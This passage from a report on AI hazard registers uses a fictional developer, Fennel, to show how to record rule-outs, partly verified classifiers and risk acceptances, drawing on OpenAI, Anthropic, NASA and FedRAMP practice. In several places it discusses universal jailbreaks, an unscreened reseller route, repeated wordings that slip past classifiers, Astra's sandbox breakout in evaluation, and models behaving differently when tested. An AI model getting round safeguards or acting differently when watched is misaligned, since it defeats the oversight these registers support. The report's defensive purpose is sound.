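The trial can't support that, mainly because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without LLMs and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, they calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with LLMs cutting completion to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

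Other results in the trial suggest that LLMs helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The LLM group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

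The status a register should record depends on the threshold. The claim that these LLMs double a novice's chances should be recorded as "not ruled out", while the pooled estimate is decent evidence against the claim that they make a typical task five times as likely to succeed. The evidence is also limited for a release in 2026, because participants used models from the summer of 2025, such as Claude Opus 4, o3 and, in the last weeks, GPT-5. Newer models may help more, and people are getting better at using them. The researchers warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. The trial also measures only part of what an attacker has to do, because participants were given a ready-made laboratory and materials, and a real attacker would not be.

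The models had done much better on written biology tests than at helping people in the laboratory. A model that fails the written tests is therefore unlikely to get a beginner through the practical work, so a developer can cite that failure to rule out the hazard. Google DeepMind has used a similar argument based on a model's inability. Once a model starts to pass the written tests, the developer can no longer use this argument and has to run something like the eight-week trial, preferably with more people, or leave the status at "not ruled out".

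### Precautionary ratings

OpenAI has reached that point several times. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on its own, as "High" in biology. OpenAI wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but was taking a precautionary approach. It used almost the same words when it released GPT-5.

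In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. It was the first to pass the thresholds on all three cyber tests, so OpenAI could no longer rule High out. OpenAI considers those passes necessary for High but not sufficient, given what the tests leave out. Failing one test could therefore keep a model below High, as happened to GPT-5.2-Codex, which was not consistent enough.

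On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the level above High. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI called its evaluations preliminary but paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, OpenAI still wrote only that Astra "may meet" the threshold, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, it declared that Astra met the threshold.

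By then, Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws. During that test, Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. This is close to the activity the threshold describes, whereas GPT-5.3-Codex had only passed substitute tests. In Fennel's fields, Astra's standing would be "not ruled out" on both August dates and "present" on 1 September.

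The main argument for a precautionary rating is that waiting for proof can be dangerous. If OpenAI had kept Astra at High until September, its staff might have spent three more weeks working with a Critical model under weaker controls. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the rating of ChatGPT agent for this reason and presented it as an example for other developers.

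The drawback is that readers can no longer tell from a "High" rating whether a model reached the threshold or nobody could rule that out. OpenAI had placed its earlier model o3 below High in biology, as BGR reported. Yet ailabwatch, in *ChatGPT Agent*, found that the new product performed similarly to o3 on OpenAI's tests. Anyone comparing the two ratings would see an increase in danger that the tests did not show. By contrast, OpenAI wrote that the biology evaluations of a later model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, "met our threshold for High capability".

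OpenAI's system cards explain the basis for a model's risk rating, but the explanation tends to get lost. Fortune (2026) quotes a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling GPT-5.3-Codex the company's first model that "hits 'high'" in cybersecurity. The company's own announcement that day said it did not have definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) appeared on 19 August, 13 days before OpenAI reached the conclusion stated in that headline.

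Precaution seems to justify applying safeguards, but not recording a hazard as "High" when testing has only failed to rule it out. A developer can apply every safeguard for High and still record the status as "not ruled out". This also keeps the question open on the record, so somebody may try to answer it. If the entry already reads "High", nobody has much reason to run a better test.

### When a rule-out expires

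A finding that rules out a hazard in a developer's newest product can be out of date within months. In November 2025, OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below its High threshold for cybersecurity but said it expected models to cross that threshold "in the near future". Less than three months later, it could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High.

A test can also become saturated, meaning that models score so close to the top that a better model can hardly score higher. A saturated test can no longer support ruling out a hazard, because that depends on the model failing the test. Anthropic already had this problem in February 2026, when it rated the risk from its models automating research as very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that models had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16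 of its staff. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the rating on this evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations.

By August, Anthropic had an unreleased model called Model 2. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company still judged that AI had not doubled the pace of AI progress, the threshold it uses as a warning sign. But it was less confident than before, because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", as Axios quotes the report.

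Anthropic has a newer test on which models can still improve. Models must find the causes of problems that its engineers have already solved, excluding those that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, handles reliably. Thezvi reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%, and two more gains of the same size would put a model above that level. If the company used this test to rule out a hazard, it would be wise to schedule a review for when a model reaches a lower score, perhaps 75%, so that there is still time to build a harder test.

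The expiry date should be counted from the date of the evidence, not the date of publication. Anthropic's report came out on 14 August but covered events only up to 15 July. It also reworded some thresholds, so a reader comparing it with the February report should check that both rule out the same claim.

Fennel's entry for H1 now reads:

- **Hazard:** the model gives a novice detailed help with making a biological weapon.
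- **Scope and model version:** Fennel 2.0, chat app and API, with web search. Does not cover versions that customers have trained further.
- **Standing:** ruled out, for the claim that the model gives usable answers to more than 2% of beginners' questions.
- **Decision:** none yet.
- **Safeguards:** none claimed. The test ran without refusal training.
- **Evidence:** test of 23 March, 0 usable answers to 300 questions, 95% upper bound 1%. Markers passed 41% of experts' answers. Limits: written answers only; the model may behave differently when tested. Earlier test of 9 March, 0 in 300 with 240 refusals: not ruled out.
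- **Author:** D. Marsh, safety team.
- **Approver:** none yet.
- **Date:** 27 March 2026.
- **Reopening condition:** a new model version, a new tool, or permission for customers to train the model further; any usable answer in the monthly repeat of 50 questions; in any case 1 July 2026.

If nobody reviews the entry by 1 July, its status goes back to "unverified", and whoever runs the next test can start from the March questions.

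## Recording a safeguard that is only partly verified

Fennel's register has to treat H2, that the model answers harmful requests, differently from H1. The model does answer some of these requests, so the entry depends on the classifier that screens them out. The register lists this classifier as "in force, partly verified" based on one test, in which it blocked 291 of 300 plain requests in English sent through the chat app. A reader also needs to know what else has been checked and what hasn't.

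### Six claims about one safeguard

Saying that a safeguard works usually involves several claims, and each needs its own evidence. If the team checks the claims in the order of the table below and stops at a given row, the right-hand column of that row gives the wording for the safeguards field.

| Claim | Evidence that counts | Entry if checking stops there |
|---|---|---|
| The team has designed it | A specification of what it should block, on which products, and how often it may fail | Planned, unverified |
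| The team has installed it | A record from the live service of the safeguard acting on a request | In force, unverified |
| It works on the cases tested | The number of attempts and failures, with the kinds of attack, the languages and the product | In force, partly verified: test result; coverage unknown |
| It covers every route | A list of all the ways a request can reach the model, a test request sent through each, and the share of traffic screened | In force, partly verified: test result and coverage, for the version tested only |
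| It keeps working after changes | The same tests, repeated after each change to the model, the safeguard or the products, and a record of outages | In force, partly verified: checked by own staff only, up to a stated date |
| Someone independent has confirmed this | A report by someone who did not build the safeguard and does not answer to those who did | In force, verified: by whom, when and for which claims |

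A simple way to check the second claim is to send the live service a harmless phrase that the classifier is set to block, and see whether the phrase gets blocked. A configuration file is not enough, because it only shows what the engineers meant to install.

To measure coverage, the engineer should compare the classifier's log with a separate count of the requests that the model answered, such as one from billing records. Coverage will always look complete if it is measured from the log alone, because the log contains only requests that reached the classifier.

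The fifth claim needs repeated checking, because a safeguard can stop working even if nobody changes it. Another team may launch a product that bypasses it, or a new model's answers may be worded differently. The entry therefore needs the date of the last check. The sixth claim can apply to any of the others. An auditor who reads Fennel's test results has confirmed less than one who attacks the classifier herself.

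A completed check can also show that a claim is false. If the engineer finds that the classifier screens 90% of traffic, she has still checked coverage, and the entry should give the figure. The verification state shows how much the team knows about the safeguard, but readers need the results to judge how well it works.

### Separate checks for medical devices and spacecraft

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, already separates the second claim from the third. Standards Malaysia's *Medical devices* (2009) reprints the standard's 2007 edition. A manufacturer must verify that it has implemented each safeguard, verify that the safeguard is effective, and record both results. An annex explains that the first check confirms the safeguard is in the final design, and the second confirms that it reduces the risk. For example, an infusion pump's alarm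 may be in the drawings and on the finished pump but still be too quiet to hear on a busy ward.

The standard's third edition came out in December 2019, according to BSI, the British standards body. BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971* confirms that this edition keeps both checks.

In the 2007 text, "verified" means that objective evidence confirms that a safeguard meets specified requirements. The evidence can be a test, a document review or a comparison with a similar, proven design. A reader who sees "verified" should therefore ask what the requirement was and whether anyone tested the safeguard. Fennel's specification requires that no more than 5% of attacks get through.

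The manufacturer must also check whether a safeguard creates new hazards. For example, Fennel's classifier might block a nurse's question about overdoses, and that hazard would need its own entry.

Neither of the two required checks quite tests whether a safeguard covers every route to a model. A pump alarm in the final design should be in every pump the factory makes, but a classifier can protect one route and be missing from another.

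NASA's *Safety Review Process* (2015) sets out how to record unfinished checks on equipment for the International Space Station. The supplier writes a report on each hazard, listing its causes, the safeguards against them and the method of verifying each safeguard. A safety panel reviews flight hazards in up to three phases as the design matures. If any verifications are still open by the last phase, the supplier moves them to a tracking log. The panel's chair can then sign the hazard report to show that the safety analysis is complete, but the equipment does not get approval to fly until the supplier has closed the verifications that apply.

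Each line of the log typically gives:

- the hazard report, and the cause or safeguard concerned;
- the verification method and its status;
- any work on the ground that has to wait for the result;
- whether the check needs an independent verifier;
- the scheduled and actual completion dates.

Some checks can only happen in orbit, when the crew switches the equipment on. These don't delay the flight, but a failed check may restrict what the crew can do with the equipment afterwards. The chair decides which checks may go into the log, so a supplier cannot postpone inconvenient ones on its own. If the design changes after the last review in a way that may affect safety, the supplier must assess the change and send the assessment to the panel.

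The field for independent verification would be useful to AI developers too. Fennel may reasonably decide that a minor hazard doesn't need an outside check. If the entry records "not required", a reader can tell that somebody made that decision, which a blank field wouldn't show.

### What a 95% success rate leaves out

On 8 April, Fennel's testers try the classifier on 200 attacks, which are harmful requests worded to get past it. The attacks are in four languages and go through both the chat app and the API. The classifier blocks 190 of them, or 95%. The exact 95% confidence interval for its true block rate on such attacks runs from 91.0% to 97.6%, so the test doesn't show whether the classifier stays within the specification's 5% limit on missed attacks. The testers record this result separately from the earlier 291 out of 300, which was for plain requests, because those are easier to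 catch.

That month, some customers are trying out Fennel 2.0 before its public release. An engineer compares the number of requests the model has handled with the number the classifier has screened, and finds that the classifier runs on 90% of traffic. The rest comes through a cloud company that resells the model, and nobody installed the classifier on that route.

Someone who reads "blocks 95% of attacks" will probably assume that 5% get through. But out of 1,000 harmful requests, only 900 reach the classifier. It blocks 855 of those and misses 45, and the other 100 go straight to the model:

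share stopped = coverage × effectiveness = 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%

So 14.5% of harmful requests pass, nearly three times as many as the reader assumed. The result at each end of the interval is:

| | Effectiveness where the classifier runs | Share stopped overall | Share that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower end | 91.0% | 81.9% | 18.1% |
| Measured | 95.0% | 85.5% | 14.5% |
| Upper end | 97.6% | 87.8% | 12.2% |

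Even at the upper end, Fennel misses its own limit by a wide margin. The engineers should extend the classifier to the reseller's route before improving it, because the existing classifier would let only 5% through if it ran everywhere, while even a perfect one would let 10% through on the present routes.

All these figures assume that harmful requests are as common in the uncovered tenth as elsewhere. They may be less common there if the reseller vets its customers carefully, or more common if attackers learn of the gap, since they would have good reason to use it. If half of all harmful requests came through the reseller, 52.5% would pass, and if all of them did, the classifier would stop none. The entry should therefore give the result for the worst route as well as the average.

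### Why failure rates don't simply multiply

Suppose Fennel plans a second classifier, which reads the model's answers instead of the requests. It would also run on 90% of traffic and catch 95% of the harmful answers it sees. Each classifier alone lets 14.5% through, but the share that would get past both is 2.1%, the product of the two rates, only if their misses are independent.

The chance that both classifiers fail is the chance that the first fails multiplied by the chance that the second fails *when the first has failed*. The second classifier's overall failure rate equals that last figure only if the two fail independently, meaning that a failure of the first does not change the chance that the second fails.

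They would not be independent if both were missing from the reseller's route, because every harmful request there would get past both. Even if their misses were independent everywhere else, the share that passes would be

10% + 90% × 5% × 5% = 10.2%

which is almost five times the multiplied figure.

The two classifiers may also miss the same attacks, since an attack that gets past one may well get past another trained on similar examples. Suppose the testers repeat their 200 attacks with both classifiers running, and six (3%) still produce a harmful answer. If the classifiers' misses were independent, the expected rate would be 0.25%. With the measured 3%, the overall share that passes is 10% + 90% × 3%, or 12.7%, so the second classifier has lowered it by less than two percentage points from the original 14.5%.

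Without a joint test, the register can safely record only the better safeguard's failure rate for the pair, because the other safeguard may add nothing. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, reports that developers test safeguards individually and together. Individual tests help them find the weak component, and combined tests can reveal weaknesses in how components interact, even when each works correctly on its own.

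Repeated requests raise the same problem. If a classifier misses 5% of harmful requests and each miss is independent, someone who needs 20 harmful answers has practically no chance of getting them all. But one way of wording the requests might get past the classifier every time, which would let that person get all 20.

### Entry H2 and its open checks

Fennel's entry for H2 now reads:

- **Hazard:** the model answers harmful requests.
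- **Scope and model version:** Fennel 2.0; chat app, direct API and reseller.
- **Standing:** present.
- **Decision:** reduce further.
- **Safeguards:** (1) Request classifier, version 1.2. Owner: R. Osei, platform engineering. In force on the chat app and direct API, partly verified. Not installed on the reseller's route. (2) Answer classifier. Owner: R. Osei. Planned, unverified.
- **Evidence:** test of 8 April, 190 of 200 attacks blocked (95%; interval 91% to 98%). Traffic count for April: 90% screened. Estimated share of harmful requests stopped: 85.5% (82% to 88%), if attackers do not favour the reseller. Share stopped on the reseller's route: none. Earlier test of plain requests in English: 291 of 300 blocked.
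- **Author:** D. Marsh, safety team.
- **Approver:** none yet.
- **Date:** 20 April 2026.
- **Reopening condition:** a new version of the model or classifier; a new route to the model; any hour in which the classifier screens less than its usual share of traffic; in any case 1 July 2026.

The team also keeps a log of open checks, modelled on NASA's:

| Open check on the request classifier | Method | What has to wait for it | Independent verifier | Due |
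|---|---|---|---|---|
| It runs on the reseller's route | Send test requests through the reseller; repeat the traffic count for a week | Public release through the reseller | Not required | 30 April |
| It still works after an update | Repeat the 200 attacks and add 50 new ones | Each release of the model or classifier | Not required | Every release |
| It withstands attacks that Fennel did not write | An outside team writes and runs its own | Public release on any route | Required | 15 May |

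The third column matters most, because people tend to let an open check slide if nothing depends on it.

### Anthropic's account of its chemical and biological safeguards

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 contains a real example of a partly verified safeguard. The main safeguard against individuals or small groups using Claude to produce known chemical or biological weapons is a set of classifiers that read requests and answers in real time and block dangerous material. These classifiers protect Anthropic's more capable models, while for weaker ones, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, the company relies mostly on the models' limited ability to help.

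Anthropic expects that an amateur would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it worries most about universal jailbreaks, which get around a safeguard on question after question, especially those that leave the quality of the answers intact. This expectation is a judgement Anthropic made after consulting outside experts. It is unsure whether a single session might be enough to help an attacker, and says it would have less confidence in its safeguards if so.

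| Claim | What it mainly rests on |
|---|---|
| The classifiers block dangerous material | Tests before their launch in May 2025; bug bounties since |
| They work equally on every platform | Regular tests with identical prompts |
| Good universal jailbreaks are rarely public | Searches for known ones |
| Most jailbreaks make the model less capable | Limited testing of those that Anthropic knows about |
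| People with exemptions are unlikely to misuse them or let others in | A description of the vetting and monitoring, and Anthropic's judgement |
| Classifier outages that let harmful answers through are rare | Anthropic's expectation |

The tests before launch are the most direct evidence that the classifiers work, but Anthropic has changed them repeatedly since. It generally runs a dedicated bug bounty before deploying a significant change, which is evidence for the fifth claim in Fennel's list, that a safeguard keeps working.

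To test coverage, Anthropic sends the same prompts to its own platform and to Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, and checks that all three block the same content. This test would have exposed Fennel's gap, provided the reseller was on the list of platforms. The published section describes the method but doesn't give the results.

In its ongoing bug bounty, Anthropic pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak. The hackers try to get informative answers to eight harmful biological questions, and software judges whether they have succeeded. On average, more than 100 hackers a month have taken part since May 2025. Because they want to succeed, their failures are stronger evidence for the safeguard than those of less motivated testers. But Anthropic chooses the questions and runs the scoring, so the check is only partly independent. The section also omits the number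 of attempts, so readers cannot calculate a success rate or an upper bound on it.

The hackers and other outside testers found jailbreaks. Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent by the time of the report, though the fixes took longer than it had hoped.

Anthropic's contractors search hidden parts of the internet for jailbreaks that people share or sell. Since May 2025, the company has not become aware of any public universal jailbreak, and the contractors have found none in private spaces. Anthropic admits that it can't easily tell whether private universal jailbreaks don't exist or its contractors failed to get into the places where people trade them.

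Anthropic had earlier predicted that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Measured in time instead of traffic, the classifiers' coverage would be at most 80% if anyone could get past them one day in five, and less in practice if attackers waited for those days. Finding none in more than six months is much better than predicted, at least for public jailbreaks.

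The claims about exemptions have the least published evidence. Anthropic lets some users work without the classifiers when their business requires it. A large life sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users have them. The government version of Claude, which runs on classified networks, doesn't require the classifiers, and Anthropic sets no limit on the number of authorised users. Anthropic vets exempt customers by hand and watches for leaked access keys. It considers misuse through an exemption unlikely, "though not implausible".

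This is another form of the assumption behind Fennel's 85.5%, because an attacker who knows about exemptions might try to get one. A register would list vetting as a separate safeguard with its own verification state. The section describes how Anthropic vets people but reports no test of whether the vetting catches people who should be refused.

Anthropic also has less evidence from actual use than it once planned to collect. Its 2025 safeguards report described offline monitoring, in which slower, more accurate classifiers would search past traffic for jailbreaks, partly to measure how often people discover them. Anthropic has since given this lower priority because it did not find the results actionable enough.

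Under Fennel's rules, the classifiers would be "in force, partly verified". Anthropic rates the overall risk as "very low but not negligible" and considers its case strong enough, which may well be right. It has redacted several passages for public safety, possibly including the missing figures, since publishing the results for the weakest platform could help an attacker. A safety case is the place to assess how much confidence the whole argument deserves.

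### One label or a label for each claim

A single "mitigated" label suits a director who has to decide on a release quickly, since five safeguards with six labels each make 30 labels. Separate labels can also let people avoid responsibility, because the tester can vouch for the test and the engineer for the installation without anyone saying whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The older industries require that decision. The text reprinted by Standards Malaysia requires a manufacturer to decide whether the overall residual risk is acceptable once it has implemented and verified all its safeguards, and NASA either approves equipment for flight or doesn't.

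A label for each claim shows the next person what to check. It also limits the work after a change. If Fennel signs up a second reseller, the engineer has to repeat the coverage check but can probably keep the result of the 200 attacks. With a single label, she would have to recheck every claim or, more likely, would leave the label unchanged.

Research on documenting safety cases gives some support for the longer record. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers in *Defeater Cards* and drew up 16 criteria for recording doubts about a safety case. Four of the criteria are that the record should state the limits of the measures that address a doubt, what should trigger a new evaluation, what risk remains and how reliable the evidence is. The researchers tried their format on two case studies and left user studies for later.

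A score such as "five of six claims verified" would be misleading, because one false claim can make the safeguard fail. For example, a classifier that isn't installed on a route gives no protection there, even if it passes every other check.

The single label works well for directors and most customers once an entry meets Fennel's rule for "mitigated", but the people who test, maintain or review the safeguard need a label for each claim. Until H2 meets the rule, Fennel's page for directors lists it as "present, being reduced; three checks open", with a link to the log.

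## Recording a risk as dismissed or accepted

Entry H4 in Fennel's register is the risk that a customer builds the model into a medical device. The safety team hasn't decided how to handle it, and the only safeguard, a usage policy that bars such devices, is unverified. The team could dismiss the risk on the grounds that Fennel doesn't sell to makers of medical devices. Or it could accept the risk, which would mean acknowledging that some customers may break the policy and choosing to tolerate that. The two decisions are easy to confuse because the team stops working on H4 either way.

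Dismissing a risk means judging that it needs no treatment, for example because the harm can't happen or another team is dealing with it. That reason may turn out to be false. Accepting a risk means recognizing that it is real and deciding to tolerate it. The person who signed the acceptance may have lacked the authority, or their reasons may no longer apply. A reviewer should therefore look for facts that contradict a dismissal, and check who signed an acceptance, why, and when it expires.

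Managers have a reason to prefer dismissing a risk to accepting it, because nobody has to sign for a harm that the company considers irrelevant. If a patient is later hurt, a dismissal shows that Fennel misjudged the risk, while an acceptance shows that a particular person knew about it and went ahead.

### Grounds for dismissal

The British defence guidance gives two grounds for dismissing a hazard, "out of scope" and "not considered credible". Crossrail's statuses "duplicated" and "transferred" suggest two more, and AI developers often also dismiss risks that fall below a severity threshold. Each of these grounds can turn out to be wrong for a different reason.

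| Ground | Example at Fennel | What would show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Not credible | The model can't steal money, because no product connects it to a payment system | Someone connects one, or a tester finds another way |
| Out of scope | The register doesn't cover versions that customers have trained further | Fennel starts to sell such versions, or no other document covers them |
| Duplicate | "The model writes malware" repeats H2 | The team closes H2 on evidence that has nothing to do with malware |
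| Below the severity threshold | The model is rude to a customer | Someone suffers a worse harm than expected, or small harms add up across millions of users |
| Handled by another party | The reseller vets its own customers | The reseller never agreed to, or its vetting doesn't work |

A risk can be called "not credible" only if the harm depends on something the system lacks, such as a payment connection, and someone can check that it is missing. If the writer only means that nobody has thought of a way for the harm to happen, the status should be "unverified".

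A hazard marked "out of scope" may still be dangerous, because the label means only that this document does not cover it. The entry should therefore name the document or team that does. An entry marked "handled by another party" likewise needs proof that the other party has agreed to handle the hazard, as at Crossrail.

An entry that dismisses a risk as "below threshold" should state the threshold, because severity thresholds vary, even between documents from the same company. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, according to a comparison of company policies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets AI laws in California and the EU, includes risks that a model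 will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. An incident that killed 200 people would exceed the second threshold for deaths but not the first.

### Reason codes in software security

Software suppliers have a standard way of giving such reasons. A commercial program usually contains components that other people wrote, and when someone discovers a flaw in one of them, customers want to know whether the program is in danger. A supplier can answer with a VEX document (short for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange), which software can read automatically. CISA's *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023), published by the US government's cybersecurity agency, allows four statuses for a product with respect to a given flaw:

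- **Not affected:** the flaw does not affect the product, and nobody needs to do anything.
- **Affected:** the flaw does affect it. The author must add a statement, which should describe what to do.
- **Fixed:** the product contains a fix.
- **Under investigation:** someone is looking into it and has not reached a final status.

There is no default status, so a customer can't read a supplier's silence as "not affected".

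A supplier who declares a product "not affected" should choose one of five standard justifications, or otherwise must explain why in writing. The justification was optional in CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022). CISA has since archived that guidance, but its examples still explain the justifications well.

| Justification | Example in software | Where it could work for AI |
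|---|---|---|
| Component not present | A product with no Java code can't have the flaw in Log4j, a Java component | Tools and access that the model doesn't have |
| Vulnerable code not present | The component is there, but the flawed function was stripped out when the program was built | Ordinary software around the model |
| Vulnerable code not in execute path | An old library ships with the product, which never uses it | Tools that are installed but that no product calls |
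| Vulnerable code cannot be controlled by adversary | A logging function runs only during installation or when hardware fails | A model that reads only the company's own files |
| Inline mitigations already exist | A built-in firewall, which users can't change, blocks the route to the flaw | Hardly anywhere |

The documentation of DevGuard, a tool that exports these codes, advises people to try them in this order, because the earlier justifications are stronger claims and easier to verify. If none fits, the supplier has to fix the flaw or accept the risk. Alrich (2023), who took part in the working group behind VEX, objects that the last three codes require proving a negative. A supplier can check whether a component is in the product, but would have to rule out every possible attack to show that no attacker can reach the flaw.

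That problem is worse for AI. An engineer can search a program for a function, but nobody can reliably search a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, for knowledge of how to make a toxin. The closest equivalent to "vulnerable code not present" would be that the developer removed the topic from the training data. The model might still have learned enough from the rest of the data, so the developer has to test it and record the result under "ruled out" or "not ruled out".

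"Not in execute path" has a similar limit. Fennel can confirm that none of its products calls a certain tool, but it can't confirm that part of the model's knowledge will never be used, since any user might write a request that draws on it. Even for ordinary software, CISA warns suppliers not to assume a single path of execution, because an attacker may be able to change it.

An adversary could control the model's input in a chat app, because users write it. Web search also lets an adversary supply input, because the model reads pages that strangers write.

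CISA reserves the justification "inline mitigations already exist" for protections that attackers can't subvert, that users can't switch off and that completely prevent exploitation by known methods. AI developers would be most tempted to use this justification, since it seems to fit a classifier. Fennel's classifier missed 10 of 200 attacks, so it doesn't meet CISA's standard and belongs in the safeguards field. DevGuard adds that the justification "silently becomes false" if someone later removes the protection.

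Three of the four statuses carry over reasonably well. "Affected" corresponds to a standing of "present", and "not affected" to a dismissal or a rule-out, depending on whether someone tested for the hazard. "Under investigation" fits a hazard that testers are working on, but a register also needs "unverified" for hazards that nobody is looking into. "Fixed" is harder to apply, because retraining may make a model less likely to do something without giving engineers a specific repair to point to.

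A VEX statement covers one known flaw in named products, and CISA leaves out attacks that chain several flaws together. But an AI risk such as "the model answers harmful requests" covers any number of possible attacks, most of which nobody has tried yet, so codes work best for narrow entries.

Fennel uses its five grounds as codes and makes the writer complete each one, as in "duplicate of H2" or "not credible, because no product connects to a payment system". An engineer who wants to add a payment connection can then search for every dismissal that depends on its absence. A code alone would be quicker to enter, but people would probably just pick the closest one. CISA treats a justification as an assertion that the reader may choose not to accept, and a reader can only make that choice sensibly if the entry includes the facts behind the assertion.

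### Who may accept a risk, and for how long

In the US military, more dangerous risks need a more senior signature. MIL-STD-882E sets the risk level by combining the severity of an accident with its probability. An instruction from the Department of Defense, DoD (2020), names who may accept each level. For an accident that could kill someone, the levels work out like this:

| Probability | Risk level | Who may accept it |
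|---|---|---|
| Occasional or more often | High | The acquisition executive of the service concerned, or of the whole department |
| Remote: unlikely, but possible | Serious | An official at the level of programme executive officer |
| Improbable: generally below one in a million | Medium | The programme manager |

A potentially fatal accident can never count as low risk unless the programme has eliminated the hazard.

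The risk must be accepted before anyone is exposed to the hazard. For serious and high risks, a user representative of equal rank to the person accepting the risk must also formally agree. During a test, this representative comes from the command responsible for the people at risk. AI developers have no obvious equivalent, because a model can harm members of the public who have never used it. On a project for a single customer, the customer's safety officer could take this role.

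Under the standard, if a programme hasn't completed the required analysis and testing of its most critical software, the software's contribution to the risk counts as high. The programme manager must then either pay for the work or prepare a formal case for accepting a high risk, which someone more senior has to approve. Fennel uses a simpler version of this rule and counts a potentially fatal risk as high until someone has tested it. Otherwise a manager could avoid referring the decision to someone more senior by not investigating the risk closely.

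At Fennel, the head of safety may accept low and medium risks, and the chief technology officer may accept serious ones. Only the chief executive may accept a high risk.

An acceptance needs a rationale as well as a name. The rationale should state the risk that remains with the current safeguards, what else the company could have done, and why it decided not to. "Accepted for business reasons" gives the next reader nothing to check. The same problem occurs when people accept remaining doubts in a safety case. For the risks its governance framework covers, OpenAI commits to documenting why it considers the risks from a model acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". In Fennel's register, those would go in the reopening condition.

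NDIA explains that a risk acceptance in the US military is valid for a given system configuration, way of operating and environment. One hazard may need several acceptances for different events. If later accidents or user feedback show that a risk is higher or lower than people thought, someone has to accept the revised risk. This works when equipment changes through a controlled process. But an AI model's circumstances can change while the model stays the same, for example when attackers share a new trick, so an acceptance should also have an expiry date.

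OpenAI decides at least every six months whether to update the risk assessment report for its most capable models. It doesn't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. The second exception saves work on a report that will soon be out of date, but people may keep using the older model after the new one comes out. A register should therefore keep the older model's expiry date until the developer withdraws that model.

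### Three kinds of exception in US government cloud services

FedRAMP, the US government's programme for vetting cloud services, has had providers keep a plan of action and milestones, which is a list of outstanding security weaknesses. A provider that thinks a weakness shouldn't be treated in the normal way can ask for one of three exceptions.

Suppose a scanner reports three flaws in a payroll service. The first is in a program that isn't installed, so the provider asks to have it recorded as a **false positive**. The second is real, but attackers could reach it only from inside a locked-down network, so the provider asks for a **risk adjustment**, which lowers the rating. The third is in an old communication method that a customer's system still depends on. The provider can't remove it without breaking the service, so it asks to have the flaw recorded as an **operational requirement**.

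A validated false positive moves to the "closed" part of the list. To get a risk adjustment, the provider has to describe what makes an attack less likely or less harmful. An operational requirement stays on the open list, according to *Managing Your Vulnerabilities, FedRAMP Style* by the cybersecurity company Coalfire. The provider can close it only by resolving whatever made it necessary and submitting evidence, such as a new scan. Coalfire adds that a provider can get an operational requirement for a high risk only after justifying a lower rating.

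If all three were labeled "accepted", an official would think the government was tolerating three flaws, when one doesn't exist, one is less dangerous than it looked and only one is a flaw the government has to accept. With separate names, the official also knows what to check. For a false positive, the official checks whether the program is really missing, and for a risk adjustment, whether the network is really locked down.

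The provider can't approve its own exceptions, though AI developers mostly approve theirs. An independent assessor can validate a false positive or a risk adjustment during the assessment. Otherwise, the request stays "pending" until the responsible official at a federal agency approves it. GitLab's *FedRAMP Vulnerability Deviation Request Procedure* requires that official's approval for all three kinds of exception, and GitLab reports its exceptions to the official every month.

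FedRAMP is now replacing this system. Ignyte, a compliance company, quotes a notice of 24 June 2026 that the older material is for reference only while the programme moves to new rules. Cloud providers should therefore check the current rules, but AI developers can still copy the distinction.

### OpenAI and persuasion

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks. The Future of Life Institute's summary of the new version lists three tracked categories: biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It also mentions "research categories" for further work, such as long-range autonomy and nuclear and radiological risks, but doesn't include persuasion in either group.

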